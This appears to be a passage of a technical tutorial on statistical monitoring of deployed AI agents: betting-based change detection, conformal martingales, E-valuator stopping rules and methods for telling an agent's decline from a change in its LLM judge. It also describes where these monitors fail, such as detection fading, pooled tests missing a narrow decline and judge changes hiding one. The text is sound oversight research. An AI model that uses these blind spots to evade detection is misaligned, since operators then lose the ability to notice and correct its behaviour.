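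For a single rate, the operator can restore an exact guarantee by adding a safety margin. If the sample contains 20 breaches in 1,000 actions, the 97.5% upper confidence limit for the rate is 3.1%. The operator then tests the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 3.1%, with $\alpha = 2.5\%$. A false alarm can occur only if the true normal rate is above the limit or the test rejects a true null hypothesis. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. But a rise to 6% takes about 330 actions to detect, compared with 112 for a bettor who knows the normal rate, and the test will probably never detect a rise to 3%. The margin also helps little with observations such as free text, where no single number describes normal behaviour.

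### Ranking each observation among the earlier ones

A conformal test martingale needs no estimate of normal behaviour, because it uses only the rank of each new observation among all earlier ones. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues have developed these tests since 2003, and Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews the theory. The monitor first gives every observation a score $s_i$ that measures how unusual it is. It then converts the rank of the newest score into a p-value,

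$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n: s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n: s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The count starts with the calibration set, so the sample simply forms the first part of the sequence.

If nothing has changed, the newest of $n$ observations is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The p-values are therefore independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To bet against this uniformity, the bettor chooses a nonnegative function $f_n$ with an average of one over the interval before each observation, and the monitor then multiplies the wealth by $f_n(p_n)$. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) shows that the expected value of the next factor is $\int_0^1 f_n(p)\,dp = 1$. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, so an alarm at $1/\alpha$ has a false-alarm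 probability of at most $\alpha$ for a calibration set of any size.

When the test monitors breaches, the score can be $X_t$ itself. After 1,000 actions with 20 breaches, if the next action is a breach, its p-value is between 0 and 2.1%; otherwise, it is between 2.0% and 100%. The bettor can reuse the ticket from the running example, which now returns 3 units if the p-value is at most 2% and about 0.959 units otherwise. This ticket is fair whether the agent's normal breach rate is 1.5%, 2% or 10%.

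The small sample now slows detection instead of causing false alarms. After a change, the new observations join the ranking, so the changed behaviour gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. Suppose the breach rate rises to 6% after 1,000 normal actions, and the bettor has one unit at that point. The bettor's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 165 actions instead of 112. It peaks near 90 after about 470 actions and then falls, because the ranking now contains so many breaches that another one no longer looks unusual. The wealth from this ticket rarely reaches a threshold of 1,000.

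Better bets help, but the number of normal actions before the change limits how much. For this change, the best possible bets on the ranks raise the log wealth on average by at most about 0.0189 for each of those actions. The maximum is 18.9 after 1,000 normal actions, which is ample. After 100 it is 1.9, or a wealth of less than 7, so the monitor will probably never detect a change that comes so early.

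The operator could prevent this fading by ranking new observations only against the calibration set. But then an unusual calibration set could again cause false alarms.

### What the ranking method assumes

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. Independent observations from one unchanging distribution meet this requirement, but many harmless patterns in an agent's behaviour violate it. If users send harder requests in the evening, or if one breach makes another more likely, some orders are more likely than others and the monitor may raise an alarm. An agent that improves from a 2% breach rate to 1% also violates exchangeability, although a bettor who bets only on low p-values would not profit from the improvement. The null hypothesis from the first section allows any of these patterns as long as no action has a breach probability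 above 2%.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches. Shuffling a day's actions removes the daily rhythm, but the test must wait for the day to end, and differences between weekdays and weekends remain. For shifts the operator expects, *WATCH* (2025) gives the observations different weights.

There is also a restriction on the bettor, who may use the earlier p-values but not the earlier observations. In the tests of the second section, an operator could read the agent's log and then choose new bets. Here that would break the guarantee. To see why, consider a bettor who bets on the next action directly and receives $a$ for a breach and $b$ otherwise. The normal rate $q$ is unknown, so the bet must be fair for every $q$:

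$$qa + (1-q)b = 1 \quad\text{for all } q.$$

The only solution is $a = b = 1$, which means placing no bet. Vovk notes that this holds for observations of any kind, and *Betting on Moments* (2026) also concludes that a martingale using the full data has no power. Useful bets are possible only because the p-values contain less information than the observations.

### The choice of score on digits and wines

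The exact guarantee does not cover how fast the monitor detects a change, which depends largely on the score. Vovk tested a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits, using a score that is high when a digit looks more like digits with other labels than like digits with its own label. In the original order, the wealth grew from 1 to $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. After random shuffling, it ended at 0.014, as expected when there is no change to detect.

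Vovk and colleagues compared scores on wine data. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, started the ranking with 1,000 other white wines and then switched to red wines. Their bettor divides the money between three accounts, using one to bet on low p-values ($\epsilon = -1$), one to bet on high p-values ($\epsilon = 1$) and one to hold money without betting ($\epsilon = 0$). Each observation multiplies the money in an account by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$. Before each observation, the bettor redistributes 1% of the money equally among the accounts. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm in 1,000 repetitions.

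| Score | Wealth reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Prediction error with sign, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Prediction error with sign, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Prediction error without sign, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Prediction error without sign, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

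The delay varies by a factor of more than 20 between scores, but little between alarm rules. With the slowest score, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. The fastest score uses only the chemical measurements, not the quality ratings. The equivalent for an agent would be a score computed from the users' prompts, which would raise an alarm when the users change, even if the agent handles the new requests well.

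The wine data also show how changed behaviour becomes the norm. Vovk and colleagues used the random forest's unsigned error to run three parallel tests, each starting with about 1,100 white wines. In one test, the wealth stopped growing about 900 red wines after the change.

The three tests came from splitting the training data into three parts. Each part served once as the calibration set while the model was trained on the other two, so no data had to be set aside permanently. If the operator acts when any test reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 3%. Waiting until two tests have reached 100 lowers this limit to 1.5%, because the expected number of tests that raise a false alarm is at most 0.03 and at least two must do so.

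A conformal bettor also loses almost all its wealth over a long normal period. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median wealth after a million normal observations was $10^{-1720}$. The remedies from the previous section also apply here. For a conformal Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with a threshold of one million, the simulated average run length was 1.125 million observations, but the median was only 0.78 million, and a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000 observations.

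### Letting the bettor work out what has changed

A fixed score is hard to choose when the observations are texts. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that a narrow score detects the change it was made for but may miss others, while a broad score covers many changes but responds weakly to each. Their betting method learns from the stream and keeps updating its estimate of what has changed.

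Before observation $t$, the bettor uses the earlier stream to choose a function $\hat f_t$, called the witness function, which should take higher values after the change than before it. When $X_t$ arrives, the monitor calculates the return

$$r_t = \hat f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat f_t(Z_i),$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ is the calibration set. It then updates the total wealth,

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

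and raises the alarm at $1/\alpha$. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with an estimated normal mean. For example, the witness function may be a classifier that gives the probability that a review comes from after the change. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a calibration average of 0.5, a review rated 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and one rated 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8.

With the true mean in place of the calibration average, $M_t$ would be an e-detector, and the average run length would be at least $1/\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues call their version an asymptotic e-detector and prove that the same lower bound holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. The proof has four conditions:

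- The bettor chooses each witness function from the earlier stream alone and never sees the calibration set.
- The witness functions take values between $-B$ and $B$, with $\lambda_t \le 1/(2B)$, and are simple enough for all their calibration averages to converge to the true means together.
- The calibration set consists of independent observations from the normal distribution, and it is independent of the stream.
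- Rare, extremely long runs do not dominate the average run length.

The first condition stops the bettor from exploiting chance features of the sample. If 3% of normal restaurant reviews mention parking, a sample of 30 calibration reviews has a 40% chance of containing none that do. A bettor who noticed this could bet that later reviews would mention parking, and profit even though the stream had not changed.

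The theorem gives no minimum size for the calibration set. An error of $\delta$ in the calibration average gives the bettor an expected profit of $\lambda_t\delta(1+M_{t-1})$ at the next observation, so it does more harm at higher thresholds, where the wealth has longer to compound. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated unchanged streams with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations. The average run length exceeded the target in every setting except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000. At a target of 300, the alarm times with 30 calibration observations were similar to those of a detector given the exact normal mean.

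These averages cover many calibration sets, but an operator has only one. In one of the simulations, the scores have a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.22. Suppose the average of 30 such scores is one standard error too low. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the size of the bets in the experiments, the false alarm then typically comes after a few hundred observations, even if the target is 10,000. About one set in six has an average at least this low. Sets with an average that is too high by the same amount almost never lead to an alarm, and their very long runs raise the overall average. This probably explains why the average run length in this simulation was far above the target. When the bettor kept relearning the witness function, the average run length was much closer to the target, perhaps because the error was no longer always in the same direction.

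### Restaurant reviews, birds and a clinical scribe

Zhou and colleagues tried several bettors, each with 30 calibration observations. The embedding bettor converts each text or image into a vector of numbers, estimates the most likely time of change and trains a classifier to separate the observations before and after it. The concept bettor uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to list key phrases, groups them into topics and turns the topics that have changed most into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The classifier then takes the model's answers as input. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the wealth of these two bettors and called the result an ensemble.

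| Stream | What changes | Normal, then changed observations | Fastest adaptive bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | 50, then up to 300 | Concepts, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50, then up to 300 | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50, then up to 300 | Ensemble, then concepts |
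| Notes by a clinical AI scribe | The vendor updates the model | 100, then up to 150 | Ensemble and embeddings |

The scribe drafts notes of rheumatology appointments at the University of California, San Francisco, and each observation consists of a doctor's edits to one draft. The researchers drew the streams from notes written within 60 days of a known update in February 2026. The embedding bettor did well because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The concept bettor was slower but more informative. Its questions about removing unnecessary content applied to 79% of the edits before the update and 60% after it, which matched the rheumatologists' impression that the drafts had become more concise. The hospital's AI team found these explanations more useful for deciding what to improve, but they cost more to produce, with a median of \$13.59 in model fees per scribe stream.

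The fixed monitors in the comparison were conformal test martingales with Shiryaev–Roberts alarms. On reviews and scribe notes, the adaptive bettors detected the change faster than these monitors at the same target run length. The conformal monitors were at some disadvantage because they used only half of the 30 calibration observations for ranking and the other half to define what counts as unusual. But the choice of score seems to have mattered more. On the reviews, a conformal monitor whose score used the true difference between the old and new reviews was slightly faster than the best adaptive bettor. When the researchers instead based the score on a description of the expected change, "a restaurant review that comments on the ambiance", the monitor was slow to detect it.

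False alarms were tested less thoroughly than delays. Zhou and colleagues ran the bettors that need no language model on 100 unchanged streams of reviews and of each kind of bird photograph, and the results were consistent with the targets. They did not run the concept bettor on unchanged streams, arguing that it uses the same betting code and differs only in its choice of features. They did not run any bettor on unchanged streams of the scribe data.

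### Stopping a single run that is likely to fail

The methods so far look for a change from one observation to the next over a long stream. An operator may also want to stop a single run of an agent that is heading for a wrong answer. Many systems do this with a verifier, a model that scores each step of the run. But stopping runs with low scores does not limit false alarms, even if the scores are accurate probabilities of success. Suppose the verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An operator who stops every run with a chance below 1% will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

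Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn verifier scores into a test with a false-alarm limit. Their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. After step $t$, the test statistic compares how likely the scores so far are in failed and in successful runs:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

If both densities were known, $M_t$ would be a test martingale, and the operator could stop a run when it reaches $1/\alpha$. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For every step they train a classifier that predicts the probability of success $\hat g_t$ from the scores so far, and they calculate

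$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 30% chance after the third step, the ratio is $(0.7/0.3)\times(0.6/0.4) = 3.5$.

An estimated ratio may have an expected value above one even in successful runs, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$. E-valuator sets a new threshold using a second group of calibration runs that were not used to train the classifiers. For each successful run in this group, it records the highest value of $\hat M_t$. A threshold above 95% of the maxima across all possible successful runs would give a false-alarm probability of 5%. A finite sample gives only an estimate of that threshold, so the method raises the estimate enough to keep the false-alarm probability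 at or below 5% with high probability.

The guarantee therefore has two error parameters. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the calibration set yields a threshold whose false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$. Averaged over calibration sets, the false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha+\delta$. With $n$ successful runs, the highest available threshold is the largest of the $n$ maxima, and the probability that even this one is too low can be as high as $(1-\alpha)^n$. The operator therefore needs

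$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs, which is 59 if both parameters are 5%. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. With 200 successful runs it can use the fifth-largest maximum, which only 2% of the calibration runs exceed. To keep the sum of the two errors at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would choose $\alpha = 4.5\%$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$, which raises the minimum to 116.

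The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each calibration run contributes only one number. But the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the new runs.

### Results on six datasets, and the limits of a guarantee per run

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of general or medical questions. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which use tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifiers were weak, with a successful run having a 59–70% chance of scoring above a failed one, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate below the chosen level on all six datasets, while a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold, slightly relaxed at the last step, exceeded that level on four.

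On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% were as follows.

| Method | False alarms in successful runs | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score used as a probability | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, relaxed $1/\alpha$ threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, threshold from calibration maxima | 12% | 36% |

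The last two methods set their thresholds in the same way, so the difference between them comes from the density ratio. On the MATH dataset, early stopping with one setting of E-valuator reduced token use by 16%, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%.

The guarantee applies to each run separately, so false alarms accumulate over runs. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 successful runs a day, the operator should expect up to five false alarms a day. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 successful runs to at most 5% would require $\alpha = 0.005\%$ per run. With $\delta = 5\%$, setting that threshold would take about 60,000 successful calibration runs.

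Setting $\alpha$ also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, and a monitor with $\alpha = 0.05$ catches 80% of the failures. Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor would correctly stop 40 and wrongly stop up to 48.

E-valuator also does not test for change over time. If the agent begins to fail twice as often, more runs will trigger an alarm, but the method has no rule for deciding whether the increase is more than chance. An update may change how the verifier scores successful runs, and the old threshold then loses its guarantee without warning. To detect such changes, an operator needs a second test that treats each run as one observation, which could, for example, apply a conformal test martingale to the highest value of $\hat M_t$ in each run.

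### A single threshold on the verifier's score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether the density ratio is worth the effort. Their monitor stops a run as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed value. They use calibration runs to choose a value that limits the false-alarm rate either on average over calibration sets or, like E-valuator, with high probability. The average guarantee needs less data. At a limit of 5%, 19 successful runs are enough.

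They compared the methods on MATH problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with calibrated thresholds, and caught them earlier, after about half of the solution. E-valuator with the threshold $1/\alpha$ again exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral when the limit was set to 5% and 10%. In the tests on harmful content, E-valuator caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, while the simple threshold caught the most in a collection of single responses.

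This seems to contradict the HotpotQA results, where a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. A likely reason is that Schirmer and colleagues used a better verifier, a newer model trained to check mathematical steps. If each score is already informative, combining the scores adds less. The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because they average the delay only over the failures that each monitor catches. A monitor that catches additional failures late in the run will look slower, even if it is no slower on the others.

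A simple threshold can also limit missed failures instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold using failed calibration runs and accept the resulting false alarms, which were more frequent for Claude than for Mistral. They say that E-valuator cannot limit missed failures in this way, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that one can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same method.

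The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, every method caught only about 50% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm level of 30%, down from over 90%.

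## Scores from a judge model that may itself change

People cannot read everything an agent does, so many operators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's behaviour. If the grades fall, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Judges change for the same reasons agents do, for example because the provider replaces the model or someone edits the prompt.

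It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge will score higher or lower than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 scored them 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 scored them 0.33 higher than Qwen 3.5. If a monitor looks for falling scores, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could cause a false alarm, and switching from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 could hide a real decline in the agent's performance.

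Li uses two monitors to distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the judge. The main one tracks the agent's scores, and the other tests whether the judge still grades a fixed set of items as it did before.

### A cheap judge for every action and a strong judge for some

Running a strong judge on every action is expensive. In Li's experiments, a call to the strong judge cost \$0.00156, eight times as much as a call to the cheap one. The cheap judge therefore scores every action, and the strong judge scores a random sample. The main monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct.

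Simply filling the gaps with cheap scores would not be valid. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, tried this shortcut on a model that predicts forest types, and the alarm came before the error rate had passed its limit. Their own method uses the sampled scores to correct the cheap ones. Let $e_i(\cdot)$ be the factor by which a bet on action $i$ multiplies the wealth, $\mu_i$ the cheap score and $y_i$ the strong score. The strong judge scores the action with probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The monitor multiplies the wealth by

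$$e_i(\mu_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,\bigl(e_i(y_i) - e_i(\mu_i)\bigr).$$

The correction occurs with probability $\pi_i$ and is divided by $\pi_i$, so its average is $e_i(y_i) - e_i(\mu_i)$. The expected factor is therefore the same as if the strong judge had scored every action. An inaccurate or changing cheap judge can slow detection but cannot cause extra false alarms.

The factor must also stay nonnegative, which limits the bets. Csillag and colleagues require $\pi_i \ge 1 - a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values of $e_i$. The ticket from the running example pays 0.959 or 3 units, so the strong judge would have to score at least 68% of the actions. For the judge to score only 10%, the bettor must reduce the bet from 2.04 to at most 0.11.

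Such small bets can cancel the benefit of the cheap judge. Suppose the agent's breach rate rises from 2% to 6%, and the cheap judge misses a fifth of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. With 10% sampling and $\alpha = 0.05$, the best constant bet of this kind takes about 1,310 actions to detect the change. Betting only on the sampled actions, without using the cheap judge, takes about 1,120.

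The cheap judge is far more useful for choosing which actions to sample. Suppose the strong judge checks every action the cheap judge flags and 5% of the rest, again about 10% of all actions after the change. The factor can then never become negative, because a flagged action always gets the payoff for its strong score, and for any other action a correction can only raise the factor. The bets can therefore be large, and detection takes about 180 actions.

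*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if reviewers check the cases where a judge model seems uncertain, a plain average of the reviewed cases can remain biased however many they check. The monitor therefore has to know each case's probability of being selected for review and divide by it.

### One test for each criterion and topic

Li's first dataset, HelpSteer2, contains 1,498 answers by AI assistants on six topics. The judges graded each answer on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. The main monitor runs a separate e-process for each of the 30 combinations of topic and criterion. The null hypothesis for each is that the mean strong score is at most 0.05 below its normal value. The 30 tests split $\alpha = 10\%$ equally, so the monitor raises the alarm when any e-process reaches 300.

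Li estimated the normal values from a calibration set. The 0.05 allows for errors in these estimates, but if an estimate is more than 0.05 too high, the false-alarm limit no longer holds.

Testing each topic separately matters when only part of the agent's work gets worse. Li simulated a decline in the helpfulness of creative writing, using answers that the strong judge had rated poorly and the cheap judge well. Tests that pooled all topics never detected the decline, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. The separate tests detected it in 2%, 50% and 72% of runs, respectively. Pooling dilutes the decline because it averages the affected topic with the others. If the six topics were equally common, a drop of 0.3 in one of them would lower the overall average by only 0.05, which the null hypothesis allows.

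The strong judge can also score more answers when the evidence starts to build up. Li sets

$$\pi_i = \pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,\min\!\left(\frac{W_{i-1}}{300},\,1\right),$$

where $W_{i-1}$ is the wealth of the relevant test before item $i$ and $\pi_0$ is a minimum sampling rate. This is valid because the monitor fixes $\pi_i$ before it receives the strong score, so the correction still has the right average.

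The saving was small. With a minimum rate of 10%, the monitor detected the decline in 47% of runs, at 28% of the cost of having the strong judge score every answer. A fixed rate of 20% detected it in 50% of runs at 33% of that cost. The cheapest setting that detected the decline at all did so in only 5% of runs, at 21% of that cost. When the strong judge scored every answer, the decline was detected in 98% of runs.

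### An anchor set that tests the judge

The second monitor uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current strong judge grades a randomly chosen anchor again. If $y$ is the judge's new score and $h$ the human one, both between 0 and 1, the monitor calculates the rescaled gap

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

which is one half when the two agree. The judge need not agree with people, because the monitor compares each gap with the average gap $q_0$ that the judge had on the whole set before monitoring began. The null hypothesis is that the expected gap is still $q_0$.

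For each criterion, one bettor bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. Their wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda(q_0 - g) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \lambda(g - q_0),$$

where each bettor chooses $\lambda$ from earlier gaps. For example, suppose $q_0 = 0.5$ and the judge gives 0.5 to an anchor that people graded 0.75. Then $g = 0.375$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the first bettor gains 12.5%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten tests, so at $\alpha = 10\%$ the anchor alarm comes when one of them reaches 100.

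The operator uses a guard window of $W$ items to interpret the two monitors' alarms. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or at most $W$ items after it, the operator concludes that the judge changed. If only the main monitor has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the operator concludes that the agent changed. With a window of 300 items and a main alarm at item 3,240, the operator waits until item 3,540 before attributing the change to the agent.

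The gap depends only on the anchor, its human grade and the current judge. A change in the agent affects none of these, so the anchor null hypothesis is still true if only the agent has changed. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of wrongly blaming the judge to at most 10%, however wide the guard window is.

There is no such limit on the opposite mistake, blaming the agent when the judge has changed. Li claims one in the conclusion, but the proofs show only that this mistake happens when the main alarm comes more than $W$ items before the anchor alarm.

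### Why the anchors must detect a change first

A stricter judge lowers the scores in both monitors, so the anchor monitor must raise its alarm before the main monitor does, or soon after. Li tested this with a simulated drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the anchor monitor took a median of 420 items to detect the drop, and the procedure wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in 98 of 120 runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items, the median fell to 120 items and the procedure never made this error. On the second dataset, summaries of Reddit posts, the number of runs with this error fell from 112 to 6.

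Each re-scoring uses only one anchor, so the amount of evidence depends on how often the judge re-scores rather than on the size of the anchor set. Li argues that a larger set speeds up detection, but the experiments changed the set's size and the re-scoring frequency together, so they don't separate the two effects. A larger set is still more representative.

Improving the main monitor makes it more likely that the agent is blamed for a change in the judge, unless the anchor monitor improves too. In tests with a stricter scoring prompt and a guard window of 50, increasing the main sampling rate from 10% to 30% raised the share of judge changes blamed on the agent from 7% to 33%. A wider guard window makes this mistake less common without extra anchor scoring per item, but the operator must wait longer before blaming the agent.

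### Two real changes of judge

Li also tested two real changes, with 200 anchors, a re-scoring every five items and a main sampling rate of 30%. Each stream had 1,200 items, and the change came after the first 300. Judging cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, not counting the human grades for the anchors. Re-scoring the anchors accounted for less than a third of the judging cost.

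The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The anchor monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. The change was not attributed to the agent in any run. This was an easy test of attribution because the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

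The second change was harder. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower of two grades when in doubt. With a guard window of 300, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs, up from 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, the verdict was "judge" in all 120 runs. The paper's abstract gives this result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results contain only two groups of 60 runs.

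In half of these 120 runs, the agent had also declined. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs because the main monitor's evidence is unreliable once its judge has changed. An operator who receives this verdict therefore still has to check the agent.

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test from the first section compares recent gaps with the baseline. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, adds up deviations from the average, and Li set its threshold on 60 unchanged streams to limit false alarms to 10%. In each table cell, the first figure is for the assistants' answers and the second is for the summaries.

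| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test on the anchors | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test would have detected every change, but it had already raised a false alarm in 16 of 60 runs on the answers and 10 of 60 on the summaries. The betting test's detection rate is 97% probably because two of its 60 runs were likewise excluded for raising an alarm too early. Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit but mostly missed the small change between versions, and its threshold applies only to streams of this length.

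### Changes that the anchors can miss

The judge changes in these last tests were real, but Li assembled the streams from stored scores and simulated the agent's decline by drawing answers from a small pool. Because the scores were stored, an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. In practice, a judge's scores vary from run to run; when Zhang and Yang had the same version score the same proposals twice, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.82. When scores vary, the baseline $q_0$ is an estimate, and as with any estimated normal rate, a small error can eventually cause a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times beforehand reduces the error, and a tolerance around $q_0$ can allow for the rest.

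A change in the judge can also leave the average gap almost the same. The newer version of the judge Gemma scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did and strong proposals 0.43 higher, so the average fell by only 0.11. A newer version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific criticisms of each. Scores from such a judge would hardly change if an agent became worse. Separate tests for weak and strong anchors would be more likely to reveal these changes, but $\alpha$ would have to be divided among more tests.

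Li's anchor monitor also pools all topics, so it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming. If people's standards change, the old human grades become a poor reference and someone has to grade the anchors again.

The right response to an anchor alarm depends on how the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang suggest recalibrating the scores if they have all shifted in the same way, rescoring the items if their order has changed, and rejecting the new judge if it gives nearly everything the same score. An operator can avoid silent updates by running a judge with public weights.

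### Human labels as the reference

It is difficult to tell whether an alarm reflects a change in the agent or in the judge, because the main monitor treats the judge model's scores as the truth. If people supply the reference labels instead, the judge serves as the cheap scorer, so a change in it cannot cause extra false alarms.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a monitor of this kind. It extends a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which uses only labelled data. In each round, people label $n$ outputs and the judge scores these and $N$ others. If $\ell_i$ is the error according to people and $\tilde\ell_i$ the error according to the judge, the estimated error rate is

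$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right).$$

The judge's terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The weight $\eta$ determines how much the judge contributes, and the monitor may adjust it using earlier rounds. The monitor raises an alarm when a time-uniform lower bound on the running average error rate exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate plus a tolerance. If the two bounds fail with probability at most $\delta_T$ and $\delta_S$ respectively, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta_T + \delta_S$. The method needs at least one human label in every round.

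The gain over human labels alone was modest. In a question-answering test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per round, the questions became harder after round 200 and the average error rate passed the limit at round 280. The alarm came at about round 500 with the judge and 530 without it. Stronger judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at round 450. As with the prediction-powered bets, the correction widens the range of possible values, so the judge helps only if it reduces the variance enough to compensate.

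The monitor tests the average since the start, so it can react slowly to a recent change. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant whose hallucination rate climbs from 28% to 63%, with a limit of 30%. Each week a judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The rate passes the limit in week 18, but the alarm comes in week 38, when the rate is about 55%.

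People must also keep labelling actions. At one review for every 16 actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs about 62 reviews a day, whereas Li's anchor set needed human grades only once, for 200 items.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Human labels and real outcomes often arrive days or weeks after the action, but a delay does not by itself invalidate the test. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, show that for a fixed system the false-alarm limit still holds if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the wealth is updated in order of arrival, and the bettor fixes the bets before each batch. Ao and colleagues, who use human reviews to choose between systems, find that late reviews postpone the decision by at most the longest delay.

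The limit fails if bad outcomes arrive sooner than good ones. Suppose customers report a breach within a day, but the operator counts an action as normal only after a week without complaints. For the first week, every label that arrives is a breach. With the ticket from the running example, each breach triples the wealth, which passes 20 at the third breach. An agent that breaks the rule at its normal rate of 2% reaches that point after about 150 actions. The operator can prevent this by updating the wealth in the order of the actions and waiting for each missing label. The bet on an action may then use only the labels of earlier actions.

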